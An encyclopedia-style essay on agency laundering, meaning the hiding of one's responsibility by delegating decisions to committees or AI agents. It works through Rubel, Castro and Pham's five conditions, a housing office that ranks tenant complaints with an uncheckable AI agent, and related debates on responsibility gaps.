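# Agency laundering through delegation to AI systems

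## What agency laundering is

Agency laundering is the wrong of hiding one's responsibility for an action by involving a process, person or machine in it, so that other people cannot get an adequate account of it. The definition in general use comes from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). "Agency" here means roughly the capacity to act for reasons and to answer for what one does. The paper is mainly about automated decision systems, but a committee or bureaucracy can also be used to launder agency, and the paper's central example involves no machine.

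An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a mail account, without a person directing each step. The person or organisation that gives it a task is the delegator. A firm might give an agent its supplier contracts and have it decide which to renew. Most delegation is innocent, whether to an employee, a contractor or a program, and the delegator usually keeps a duty to see that the work is done properly. But an agent puts distance between the delegator and the result. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that computers tend to blur the link between what a person did and its effects, partly because many people help build and run them and partly because the effects appear far away or much later. When a supplier asks why it lost its contract, the firm can easily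 answer that "the system decided", which may be true but incomplete. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what the firm was responsible for.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Rubel and his co-authors take their account of responsibility from a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). A ship's captain, in charge of the safety of his passengers and crew, got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost the ship with all aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors disagreed. He always blamed the exceptional winter storms. A criminal court convicted him of negligence, and a civil court found him liable for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that he is also morally responsible for the deaths.

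Hart deliberately uses "responsible" in several senses in his story, and Karin Boxer identifies each one in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. Hart distinguished four senses: role, causal, liability and capacity. Rubel and colleagues treat role, causal and capacity responsibility as components of moral liability, which a person has when all three are present.

Role responsibility is having a duty in some matter. The captain, for example, has a duty to look out for bad weather and obstacles and to plot his course accordingly. Hart used "role" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role responsibility while the trip lasts. Rubel and colleagues also include duties that everybody has, such as operating heavy machinery carefully or bargaining in good faith, so a delegator does not need an official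 position to have a role responsibility. They require the role to be morally justifiable, so a job in a criminal gang confers no responsibility of this kind.

To be causally responsible for something is to be a key part of why it happened, so an explanation of the wreck that left out the drinking would be a bad one. Things can be causes as well as people, so the captain's claim about the storms makes sense as a claim of causal responsibility. A committee's vote or a program's output can be a cause in the same way. An outcome can also have several causes. Having caused something does not settle whether one is morally responsible for it. This distinction is standard in the field and appears, for instance, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

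A person has capacity responsibility for an outcome if they had the ability and information needed to answer for it. Suppose that the captain drank because of extreme clinical anxiety. He would still have caused the wreck, but he might have lacked the capacity to be morally responsible for it, though he might still be partly responsible if his own earlier choices had brought him to that state. A person can also lack capacity because they had no way of foreseeing the consequences. Rubel and colleagues count what someone could have found out under reasonable conditions, as well as what they actually knew. This is probably the most important detail in the scheme for anyone who delegates work to a machine, because they cannot plead ignorance of what they would have found by looking. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody had enough knowledge or control to answer for a machine's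 harm, which is a different problem from laundering.

### Owing an account

A captain who meets all of these requirements is morally responsible. One account of what this means comes from Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson thought that people hold one another responsible by forming attitudes such as resentment and admiration, and that these attitudes belong to relationships between people. A passenger may resent the captain for running onto the rocks, or admire him for getting the ship through a gale. If an autopilot gets the ship through, the passenger may well be impressed or relieved, but respect for the software would be out of place. A machine can therefore help cause an event without being something that anyone can sensibly hold responsible.

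Marina Oshana objected that people's resentment of somebody does not show that he is responsible, since they might resent the wrong man. Resentment is fitting *because* the person is responsible, so something else has to make him responsible. She proposes that a person is responsible for his behaviour exactly when he ought to account for it by stating the beliefs or intentions behind it. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith holds the closely related view that a person is responsible for a thing if her connection to it makes it sensible to ask her for the reasons that justify it. For Smith, blame amounts to a demand for those reasons.

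Rubel and colleagues side with Oshana and Smith. An account, as the term is used here, is a statement of one's own reasons, intentions and actions that the people entitled to ask for it can understand. A description of how a decision system works is not an account, because it leaves out why somebody chose to use the system and what they meant it to do.

Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that these are three distinct conceptions of responsibility, and that T. M. Scanlon's influential theory conflates the first two and neglects the third. Rubel and colleagues are aware of this dispute but claim they do not need to settle it, because every view in this family allows that it is appropriate for responsible people to explain their intentions and reasons. Shoemaker might object that this treatment is too quick. But the theory of laundering needs only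 the modest claim that when someone is responsible for something, some others may fairly ask them why they did it, and the theory could still hold if responsibility turned out to involve more than that.

### The chair and the committee

An example set at the invented Cheese State University, where department chairs control the curriculum, illustrates the definition. One chair and several of her colleagues want to get rid of phlogiston studies. (Phlogiston is a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.) She could do this alone by removing courses, reassigning instructors and altering degree requirements, but she does not want to face the anger of the department's phlogiston scholars. So she hands curriculum decisions to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. The committee abolishes it. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she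 answers that it was the committee's decision.

Rubel and colleagues draw five conditions from the case. A person or organisation launders its agency when all five hold:

1. **It is morally responsible in some domain.** The university gives the chair authority over the curriculum, so she has a duty there, and she has the power to change it.
2. **It sees to it that something or someone else becomes part of the cause of what happens in that domain.** The chair appoints the committee, and without the committee's work the change would not come about in the way it does.
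3. **It credits that other party, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality, relevance or reliability.** By setting up a committee the chair implies that its members will weigh the evidence fairly and might surprise her. She knows that they will not.
4. **Through 2 and 3, it obscures how far it was itself the cause.** The committee looks like the body that decided, and the fact that the chair arranged the result drops out of sight.
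5. **Because of 4, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.** The phlogiston scholars hear about a committee. They do not hear that the chair wanted their subject gone and picked the members to get rid of it.

The other party needs only *some* of the causal responsibility, and the launderer obscures the *scope* of its own share, so the chair can launder her agency while admitting that she set up the committee. Condition 3 can be met without anyone saying anything, since relying on a body or a tool for a serious decision implies that it is fit to make one. The conditions are also causally linked. The poor account in condition 5 has to result from the obscurity in condition 4, which has to result from bringing in the other party and vouching for it. A chair who abolished the subject herself and then refused to discuss it would also fail to give an account,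 but she would not be laundering her agency.

The chain also rules out simple blame-shifting. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, the 2021 version of their account, Rubel, Castro and Pham consider someone who blames a mishap solely on a computer, which they call, taken by itself, a straightforward denial of responsibility. Hart's captain does much the same when he blames the storms. He did not arrange for them, and nobody thought they were exercising judgment on his behalf, so the court could test his excuse openly, and it did. The chair's excuse is harder to challenge because she set it up beforehand and a committee did meet and vote.

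The five conditions do not require the other party to be a group of people, since the definition covers "some process, person, or entity". Suppose the chair skips the committee, gives an AI agent the department's records, and tells it to recommend cuts based on enrolment, knowing that phlogiston courses have the fewest students. The agent recommends cutting phlogiston, as she expected, and she announces that an impartial review of the data has found the subject unsustainable. Her choice of enrolment as the measure determined the result, so a colleague who checks every line of the agent's calculations will find no errors but will not learn why the subject was cut.

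### The democratic chair

In a different version of the story, the chair again thinks that phlogiston studies should be abolished, and she knows that the subject has so few supporters in the department that any full committee will have a majority against it. She gives the decision to a committee anyway, because she is committed to inclusive, democratic governance. The committee abolishes the subject.

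The facts in the democratic version are nearly the same as in the first. The chair is responsible for the curriculum, she has made a committee part of the cause, and she has implied that it is a proper body to decide, so conditions 1 to 3 hold. Rubel and colleagues grant that condition 4 plausibly holds too, since the committee's existence may hide her part in getting the subject reviewed at all. The versions differ on condition 5. In both, the members of the department will suppose that the chair only has to explain why she formed a committee. In the democratic version they are right, because she formed it in the belief that the department ought to settle such things together, and once she has said so she owes them nothing more. In the first version that explanation would be false, because she formed the committee to get a particular result.

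Both chairs know how the vote will go and get the outcome they prefer, so foreknowledge cannot be what makes a delegation laundering. This matters to delegators because people often hand over a task with a good idea of what will come back. Laundering depends instead on how the account a delegator offers compares with the reasons that actually moved them.

Agency laundering does not seem to require an intention to conceal anything. Rubel and colleagues do describe the first committee as a sham that the chair set up to avoid having to account for herself, which suggests a purpose to conceal. But at the end of the paper they say that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with their definition, and they leave open how much it would matter morally. The two remarks are consistent because none of the conditions mentions a wish to hide anything. A manager might adopt a screening tool in good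 faith, describe it as objective because the vendor did, and then sincerely tell a rejected applicant that the tool made the choice, when she had set its criteria herself. Conditions 4 and 5 look satisfied even though she meant no harm. She is surely less to blame than the chair, but the applicant, like the phlogiston scholars, still lacks an account from the person responsible for the decision.

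### What the wrong consists in

Abolishing phlogiston studies may itself have been wrong, but Rubel and colleagues assume that the decision was permissible on its merits, to see whether any objections remain. They find two.

One wrong is that the chair deceived her colleagues by leading them to believe that an open-minded body would consider the question. The people who work in a department have a claim to understand something this important about their professional lives, whatever the merits of the decision.

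The other wrong is that the chair has forestalled a demand for reasons. The paper treats this as the deeper wrong and the defining feature of laundering. If being responsible means owing an account, then someone who arranges matters so that nobody can ask for one has escaped the core of responsibility. The phlogiston scholars might challenge the committee's arguments or procedure, but they have no particular reason to suspect that they should be questioning the chair instead. An open lie would at least give them a statement to check.

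A person can therefore launder their agency while doing their job well. The chair may have been right about the curriculum. Rubel and colleagues also imagine a trial court that deliberates properly over a sentence but, instead of giving its reasoning, writes only that it agrees with a risk-scoring program's assessment. The court has otherwise met its duties in deciding, and the sentence may be just, but the defendant cannot learn why he received it, and the program appears to have done reasoning that the court did itself. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that a role can include a duty to be open about one's own part in a decision, in which case laundering also breaches the duties of the role. A good result does not show that a delegation was free of laundering, though it usually means that fewer people will ask about it.

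People may be entitled to ask for an account of a decision even if it did not hurt them. In the 2021 version, Rubel and colleagues argue that how a school district fires teachers, or how a very large company places its advertising, is a matter of legitimate general interest, and that laundering there wrongs more people than the individuals with a complaint. They think this applies especially to public bodies, whose legitimacy depends on public trust. It is less clear how far it applies to private firms, and they do not say who may demand an account of, for example, a small company's choice of supplier.

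### Is it only a metaphor?

The name comes from money laundering. A criminal who cannot spend a large amount of illicit cash without attracting attention mixes it with the takings of a legal cash business, so that the whole sum looks like ordinary income. The business must have real customers for this to work, just as a committee must actually meet to be of use to the chair. Rubel and colleagues claim that a person can hide where an action came from by mixing it with other, unsuspicious actions. They say they are not arguing by analogy, since decisions are not like cash.

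In 2019 Rubel and colleagues argued that agency laundering is "a concept and a name, not merely a metaphor". They were answering the possible objection that a figure of speech does not help anyone analyse who is responsible for what a machine does. They said they did not mean the term metaphorically, or at least no more so than "money laundering", which names a definite kind of conduct even though criminals do not literally wash banknotes. By 2021 they had partly conceded the point, writing that money laundering "is of course metaphorical" and that the metaphor is useful because it gives lay readers the gist before the full argument.

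The retreat does little damage, because the five conditions never depended on the laundering metaphor. One could drop the word "laundering" and still ask whether any delegation meets them. The stronger reply, which also appears in both versions, is that the concept separates cases that look alike, such as the two chairs, and can identify a wrong even where the underlying decision may have been blameless. The authors then apply the concept to Facebook, Uber, the Houston schools and a Wisconsin sentencing case called *Loomis*, and do not find laundering in all of them.

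A reviewer asked the authors whether a person might be laundering accountability rather than agency. They answer that the person launders agency, making their own part in the affair look smaller than it was, in order to avoid accountability. Similarly, a criminal launders money to avoid having to explain where he got it.

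## Whether giving an agent work nobody can check is laundering

A delegator often cannot confirm that an AI agent did its work properly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that how someone delegates a task should depend partly on how easily the result can be verified. The delegator need not trust whoever wrote a mathematical proof, because the proof is easy to verify. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so they say it requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

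A task is uncheckable if the delegator, when it uses the result, lacks the means to confirm the result or how the work was done. Whether a task is uncheckable therefore depends on who delegates it and when. A bank might easily check work that a small charity could not, and the charity might be able to check it a year later with more staff.

Whether delegating a task nobody can check is laundering depends on whether the delegator vouches for the agent, whether this hides the delegator's own role, and whether people then don't get an account that the delegator owes them (conditions 3 to 5). Conditions 1 and 2 don't help to decide this, because almost any delegation meets them. For example, somebody who gives a parcel to a courier has a duty to get it delivered and makes the courier part of the cause of what happens to it.

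### One task and three managers

Suppose a city's housing office has 12,000 letters from tenants complaining about damp, and enough inspectors to make 300 visits before winter, which is six weeks away. Two clerks, each reading a letter every five minutes, would need about three months to read them all, and would still know only what the tenants had written. So the manager gives the letters to an AI agent. The agent looks up each flat's repair history, writes to some tenants for photographs and returns a ranked list, and the inspectors visit the top 300. They will see whether those flats are damp, but nobody will visit the other 11,700 in time, so nobody will know how many dangerous ones the agent missed.

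A candid manager writes to every tenant. She explains that the office had too few inspectors, that she chose to let an AI agent rank their letters, and that she cannot tell whether it ranked them well. She also explains why she expected it to do better than picking letters at random. Anyone who thinks their flat is dangerous can ring her office.

Condition 3 probably still holds for the manager. Rubel and colleagues say that a school district vouched for a scoring program simply by using it for high-stakes decisions about teachers, and the manager is also relying on her agent for something serious. In her letter she withdraws any claim that the ranking is reliable, but by using it instead of a lottery she still implies that it is better than one. Conditions 4 and 5 fail because the tenants know who decided to use the agent and why, so she has not laundered her agency. She may still have made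 a bad decision, and her letter gives the tenants the information they need to criticize it.

A confident manager uses the same agent in the same way, but her letter says that the office's assessment system has examined each case and found that the tenant's flat does not need an urgent visit. She has no evidence that the system can judge this. A tenant who reads the letter will suppose that somebody established a fact about his flat, and if he complains, he will argue about the damp. He will not think to ask why the manager relied on a ranking she had never tested, which is what she ought to explain. This case meets all five conditions for agency laundering.

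An evasive manager has two products to choose from at the same price. One stores a short reason beside each flat, which a clerk could compare with the tenant's letter. The other returns a bare list. She buys the bare list because a tenant's lawyer will find nothing in it to take apart. Rubel and colleagues call it "preemptive laundering" when someone sets up a system expressly to avoid having to answer for what it does. (Keeping one's instructions to an agent vague could serve the same purpose, and experimenters have studied whether people do this.)

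The evasive manager could send out the candid manager's letter word for word. Its claims that the office was short of inspectors and that nobody could check the list would be true, but it would omit that she could have had a list that was easier to check and chose not to. Admitting that work is uncheckable is therefore not enough to clear a delegator, because the admission can be part of the excuse. The two managers differ in the same way as the two chairs at Cheese State, where only the democratic chair could state her real reason for setting up the committee. If the evasive manager told the tenants that she had picked the product to hold off their lawyers, she would not be laundering her agency.

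### The case for "yes"

One could object that the candid manager's conduct contradicts her letter. She says she cannot vouch for the ranking, yet she uses it to decide where to send every inspector. If using a tool for a serious purpose implies that it is fit for that purpose, a one-sentence disclaimer may do little to cancel that implication.

The objection seems right that the tenants will infer she believes the ranking is worth using, and she does believe it. But an implication doesn't mislead anyone if the delegator believes it, has some grounds for it and has spelled it out. The objection does show that she has to tell the tenants what her grounds are, even if all she has is a salesman's word that the agent will beat a lottery.

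A more serious argument starts from the difference between an agent and a committee. The phlogiston scholars could at least question committee members, who could defend their vote. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a person who delegates a task to someone else also hands over some responsibility for carrying it out, but that this cannot happen with an AI system, which has to run once someone presses the button and cannot object. The claim that it cannot object is too strong. Tomašev and colleagues describe current models as complying unless a request trips their safety training, which means that they do refuse some things. But even if a system can refuse a task, it still cannot take the blame for doing it badly.

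Saying "the agent decided" can sound as though somebody has given reasons when nobody has. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake a machine for a moral agent. A tenant who hears that an AI agent rejected his application may think he knows who is responsible.

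Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, hold that moral duties bind people who can swap places and share reasons with one another. A loan applicant can demand that a bank employee judge her on merit because she would accept the same demand if she were the employee. A machine cannot take part in this, since it does not justify its actions by moral norms and has nothing at stake, so the employee has to supply the reasons. If he approves whatever an opaque system recommends, the only reason he can offer is that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini conclude that he is then no longer exercising his own agency and has become an instrument of the system.

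Applied to the housing office, the argument is that no human has a reason for the decision about any particular flat. The candid manager can explain why she used an agent, but not why the family on the third floor got no visit. If she owes them that explanation, being open about everything else does not provide it.

Brand and Nannini go too far in saying that "the AI said so" is the only reason available. An employee may know that loans approved by the system have mostly been repaid, which is a respectable reason to follow it, even though it isn't specific to this applicant. People trust thermometers on the same basis. The argument has more force for uncheckable tasks, where a track record is often missing too. An employee who has neither the system's reasons nor evidence of its past performance has no other reason to give.

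Even then, this may not be laundering. Condition 5 requires the poor account to result from the obscurity in condition 4. The candid manager cannot give the third-floor family a reason specific to their flat because nobody has one, and she has told them so. She is like someone who decides by drawing lots. Whether she wrongs them depends on what her role requires. A criminal court owes a defendant reasons for his own sentence, so a judge who sentenced by an uncheckable method would do wrong however openly he did it. A school that allocates places by lottery owes parents a defence of the lottery, but does not owe each of them a reason why their child did not get a place. Housing inspections fall in between, and people could reasonably disagree about what the family can demand.

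The same distinction answers an argument about delegation in general that Karpova (2025) makes in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*. She says delegation is ethically permissible because the delegator retains control, oversight and accountability for the outcome, and that a machine that behaves unexpectedly breaks this combination. A task nobody can check lacks most of the oversight from the start. That may well make it wrong to delegate, but laundering is a failure to answer for the decision, and a delegator with poor oversight can still answer fully for choosing to go ahead.

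### The case for "no"

People often rely on work they cannot check. A patient under anaesthetic cannot watch the surgeon, and company directors cannot redo the audit. Nobody thinks the directors launder their agency when they tell shareholders that an auditor has passed the accounts. If relying on unchecked work were laundering, most of professional life would qualify.

This is a good argument against condemning all uncheckable delegation, but the comparison makes the housing manager's decision look more defensible than it is. The patient risks his own body and has to justify that to hardly anybody, whereas she risks other people's homes. The directors' position is closer to hers, but their auditor can explain why she signed and could lose her reputation if she was careless. Although the directors cannot check the audit themselves, another accountant could go through the books later. In the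 housing case, the inspectors will discover the agent's false alarms but not its misses, unless a tenant falls ill and somebody makes the connection.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the general problem as trust calibration, which means matching the trust placed in a delegate to what the delegate can actually do. They report that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so an agent's confidence is a poor guide to its reliability. Experience corrects the delegator's trust when the task can be checked, but otherwise that trust may stay where it started. The paper also notes that in high-consequence tasks the cost of monitoring an AI delegate may make a human the cheaper choice. The manager should be able to say she considered that possibility.

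The other argument for "no" is that a delegator who discloses everything hides nothing. Rubel and colleagues appear to accept it. In the 2021 version of their account, they imagine an agency that has to estimate how likely accused people are to reoffend. Its human assessors are arbitrary, so it brings in an automated system and acknowledges the system's biases. They compare the agency with the democratic chair, even if the system creates a responsibility gap, because the agency has to account for its decision to deploy the system and has not obscured that decision. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a compatible view by comparing myths such as Talos and the Golem with early automata and computers. It concludes that the ethical risk in AI comes from displacing human responsibility, not from the autonomy of machines. Reading myths cannot establish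 this, but the conclusion fits the case of the three managers, who all use agents that are equally hard to check.

Disclosure has to reach the people affected and include the delegator's actual reason. The standing notice that an AI system can make mistakes meets neither requirement, since a tenant cannot learn from it who chose to rely on the system for his flat, or why. With that qualification, the better case is that giving an agent work nobody can check is not in itself laundering. It makes laundering easy, however, because a delegator who offers any reassurance about the result is vouching for something it does not know, and few people can contradict the delegator.

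### Errors the delegator could not have known about

The definition runs into a difficulty when nobody can check the agent's work. People can launder their agency only over events for which they are morally responsible, and that depends on their having had access to the relevant information. If the manager could not have known that the agent had missed a dangerous flat, she seems not to be morally responsible for the miss, and so has no account to give and nothing to launder. The less a delegator can check, the less it could launder, so the evasive manager would succeed completely in avoiding responsibility.

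Part of the answer is that access includes what one could reasonably have found out. Rubel and colleagues add that the degree of a company's agency laundering also depends on how much it could have known about a problem. The manager's ignorance therefore excuses her only to the extent that she could not reasonably have learned more.

She could have checked quite a lot of the agent's work. She could have run it on last winter's letters and compared its ranking with what the inspectors found. That would have taken little effort, though it would not have covered the flats that nobody visited. She could also have set aside 20 of the 300 visits for flats chosen at random from those the agent ranked low. If one in five of these low-ranked flats were dangerous, 20 visits would find at least one with a probability of about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only one in a hundred were dangerous, the probability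 would drop to about 18%, and she would most likely conclude that the low-ranked flats were safe while more than a hundred dangerous ones went unvisited.

Such a test could not settle whether the agent was right about a particular flat that nobody visited, so the task would remain uncheckable in the sense that matters to that tenant. But the test could have shown the manager that the ranking was badly wrong, and if she did not look, she is responsible for acting on a bad ranking. Her responsibility for a rare miss, which she could not have discovered by any reasonable means, is small or perhaps nil. People might reasonably disagree about the 20 visits, since they would be taken from 20 families the agent had ranked higher. The test on last year's letters takes no visits from anyone, and a manager who skipped it would need a good excuse.

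Her responsibility for the decision to delegate does not shrink. Deciding how to use the inspectors was her job, so she had role responsibility. The inspectors went where they did because she handed the ranking to an agent, so she had causal responsibility. She also had the information that mattered for this decision, because she knew she would be unable to confirm the result. She could know that the agent might miss some flats, and that she would not find out, without knowing which ones. She owes an account of why she went ahead anyway, including what she did to limit the damage, even if every ranking turned out to be right.

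This is why a delegator can launder its agency by pleading ignorance. Rubel and colleagues discuss a learning toy that knocks over a toddler. The maker sold it without full testing, but in their view it has not yet obscured anything. If it then says that the learning process was opaque and that it could not have anticipated the injury, it meets condition 4, because it is drawing attention away from its decision to sell the toy without full testing. The housing manager would do the same by telling a sick tenant that nobody could have known. That may be true of his flat, but he is entitled to hear about the decision she made knowing the risk.

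Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility for the outcome itself stays with the delegator. Di Nucci claims that all of it does, as Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. In one variation on Di Nucci's examples, a hospital's management team lets a machine allocate the budget between treatments and something goes wrong. The team would have been responsible if it had allocated the money itself, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing the machine should change that. Danaher thinks some responsibility is lost, because the decision to delegate is a step removed from the decision the delegate makes, and one can be blameless when the other is not. For example, two farmers who take a quarrel over a field to an arbitrator are not to blame for how he divides it.

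The arbitrator example weakens Di Nucci's claim about human delegates, but unlike a machine, an arbitrator can answer for the division himself. The question of laundering does not depend on who is right, because Danaher accepts that people can hold a delegator responsible for deciding to delegate. A delegator who hides that decision launders its agency on either view.

The company that sold the agent may also have known something the manager didn't, such as that the agent ranks short letters too low. Karpova proposes spreading responsibility over developers, deployers, users and regulators according to how far each can foresee and prevent harm, and she stresses that the aim is not to dilute it. In the housing office's case, the seller should explain what it knew, and the manager should explain why she did not ask. The manager would be laundering her agency if she used the seller's share of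 responsibility to make her own look smaller than it was.

### Whether laundering needs an intention to hide

The evasive manager means to escape questions, and on any view she launders her agency. The confident manager is a harder case. If she honestly believes that the system examined each flat and determined which were urgent, she is in the same position as the manager who sincerely told a rejected applicant that a screening tool had made the choice.

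Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering must be intentional, but they come close to settling it when they discuss Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers find antisemitic audiences. They think people could reasonably dispute whether the company knew this could happen or was merely negligent, but that either way "Facebook laundered whatever degree of agency it had". Negligence is a failure to find out or take care, and does not involve a plan to hide anything. So on their view laundering happens whenever the conditions hold, and the amount laundered depends on how responsible the person was to begin with.

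This gives a sensible ranking of confident managers. Suppose one asked the seller for test results, received fabricated ones, and repeated them in good faith, while another never asked. Both told the tenants that the system had information it lacked, and neither gave them an account of the decision to rely on it. But the one who never asked could easily have learned the truth, so she had more responsibility and laundered more of it.

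It seems better to decide whether somebody laundered their agency without considering intention, and to let intention determine how much blame they deserve. One objection is that "laundering" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty, so a concept that covers honest mistakes risks turning every clumsy letter from a housing office into a moral offence. But the conditions exclude most clumsy letters. A manager who sends a merely confusing letter has not vouched for an agent, and one who vouches for an agent while making clear who chose it and why has not hidden anything. Requiring an intention would also be unfair to the tenant. He lacks the same explanation whether the manager deceived him or was herself deceived, yet he would have to prove her state of mind before he could complain of laundering. That would be difficult, and more so with an organisation, which usually has several motives at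 once.

Completely innocent laundering is probably uncommon when nobody can check the work, because a delegator usually knows that it has not checked the result, even if it does not know that the result is wrong. When a tenant asks the honest manager how the office knows that his flat is safe, she could tell him that the office has not checked. If she keeps answering that the system assessed it, she can no longer claim that she did not realise what she was leaving out.

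### Danaher's defence of delegating tragic choices

All of this assumes that somebody ought to answer for what the agent does, or at least for the decision to use it. Danaher argues that people should want less responsibility for some decisions, and should welcome machines because they reduce it. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy or cancel them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, has a duty to both. She may have good grounds for saving the younger one, but she still has a duty to the older one.

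Danaher takes this last idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Somebody who believes he was married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at a university in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Moral conflicts leave a similar remainder, which people feel as guilt or regret.

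Danaher says people cope with tragic choices by pretending there is no conflict, getting someone else to decide, or deciding and living with the consequences. Each has drawbacks. Handing the choice to other people moves the distress onto them, as happens with the moderators who look at traumatic material so that social media users don't have to. People who decide for themselves can be blamed for a choice that had no right answer. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks this helps only if people also accept the responsibility gap and stop trying to trace responsibility for the result back to a human being. Most writers on the subject treat such gaps as something to close. A legal scholar who had argued for closing them in the case of autonomous weapons welcomed the paper's challenge to that assumption in a review for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend one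 another's work.

He considers the objection that this would license agency laundering, and answers that laundering is a problem only if somebody ought to be responsible. If nobody should have to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, nothing of equivalent value gets laundered. He admits that unscrupulous people might call an ordinary choice tragic to dodge blame for it. To prevent this, he wants people to deliberate openly before they delegate, about whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm, without anyone being found liable. He restricts the argument to systems that people have good reason to think reliable and that engage with the moral trade-offs involved.

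Danaher's defence may apply to part of the housing office's task. With 300 visits and far more than 300 people in need, choosing between a baby in a slightly damp flat and a pensioner in a very damp one may well be tragic. But much of the agent's work is to estimate which flats are dangerous, and that is a factual question with right and wrong answers, even though nobody can check them in time. The defence does not extend to the factual part of a task, and many uncheckable tasks, such as finding faults in a large program, are almost entirely factual.

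Danaher's requirement of reliability is also hard to apply to work nobody can check. The tragic part has no right answer to compare the agent's choice with, so reliability can only mean that the agent makes the trade-offs people agreed on beforehand. One could test this by giving the agent two imaginary tenants and seeing which it puts first. Yet Danaher also says that people may sometimes prefer an opaque system, one that does not show how it weighs considerations, because spelling out the trade-offs would put the burden back on whoever wrote them down. It is hard to be confident that a system handles the trade-offs well while preferring not to know what they are. Tests on imaginary cases would ease this tension somewhat, but they would also reveal the trade-offs, at least roughly, and then someone would have to approve them.

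Danaher's safeguards bring him closer to Rubel and colleagues than his thesis suggests. An office that debated in public whether to hand the choice to an agent, and published its reasons, would have explained its decision to delegate. Like the candid manager, it would not be laundering under Rubel and colleagues' definition. The remaining disagreement is about the family that asks why its flat came 301st. Danaher would say that if the choice was truly tragic, the family should not expect anyone to take responsibility for the ranking. Brand and Nannini would insist that a person should be able to give the family a reason.

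Danaher is persuasive about near-ties. If two flats are equally bad and there is one visit left, blaming the manager for the outcome would be unfair, and she might as well toss a coin. He considers this suggestion and replies that in larger allocations people want some weighing of the competing claims, not pure chance. But then somebody chose the weights, or chose a system without asking what its weights were. A tenant whose flat ranked low because the system gives little weight to old age may want to ask that person why, and money from an insurance fund would not explain the decision. The relief Danaher describes goes mainly to the people who would otherwise have to decide, while the tenants lose the chance to ask them for their reasons.

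## How laundering differs from other ways responsibility is lost

When a tenant cannot get anyone to answer for his damp flat, agency laundering is only one possible explanation. Perhaps nobody was responsible for the failure, or the office has blamed an inspector who could not have prevented it. Writers on technology have named several such failures, and the terms overlap. Anyone judging a delegation has to tell them apart because they call for different remedies. For example, a launderer should give the account she has been withholding, but someone who was never responsible has none to give.

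### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. In his view, an operating manual transfers control of a device from its maker to its user by describing what the device will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users do not expect candles to explode.

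Machines that keep learning after their sale disrupt this arrangement, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet. It learns by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, then gallops into a small child and injures him. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on. Matthias thinks that in a growing number of such cases, nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

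He does not think people can solve the problem by checking the machines. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. An expert could confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the system. Many other tasks that people can't check have the same structure.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether responsibility gaps really exist. In their version of the toy case, the maker blames an opaque learning process, which distracts from its decision to sell a toy it had not fully tested. They conclude from this case that invoking a responsibility gap can be a way of laundering agency.

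Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote about a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive. He allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings but calls this "a different point", though it is the main point for somebody judging a delegation. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because a figure for how well most lifts perform does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. That is true, but he accepts that errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. The maker is therefore in the housing manager's position and has to answer for going ahead.

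Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several of them, including one who suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility, as organisations do. Others think that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces gaps to how people structure delegation rather than to the complexity of the machines. If the doubters are right, a company is always wrong to claim that nobody was responsible, and the claim is more likely to be an attempt to shield somebody from blame.

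A judge can avoid settling this dispute by asking whether anyone would be answerable for the harm if everyone involved told the truth about what they did, knew and could have found out. In Rubel and colleagues' version, the maker would have to admit that tests were missing, so it has something to answer for. If the maker had tested the toy thoroughly and warned the parents about the risks it could not rule out, the injury might be a genuine responsibility gap or simply an accident.

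Organisations can produce something similar by approving more work than they can read. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how, when AI agents produce work faster than people can verify it, reviewers eventually stop verifying and approve items based on indirect signs, such as passed automated tests. Every item has an approver, but nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. According to the paper, adding more automated tests makes the problem worse, because reviewers get more reassuring signs but no more time.

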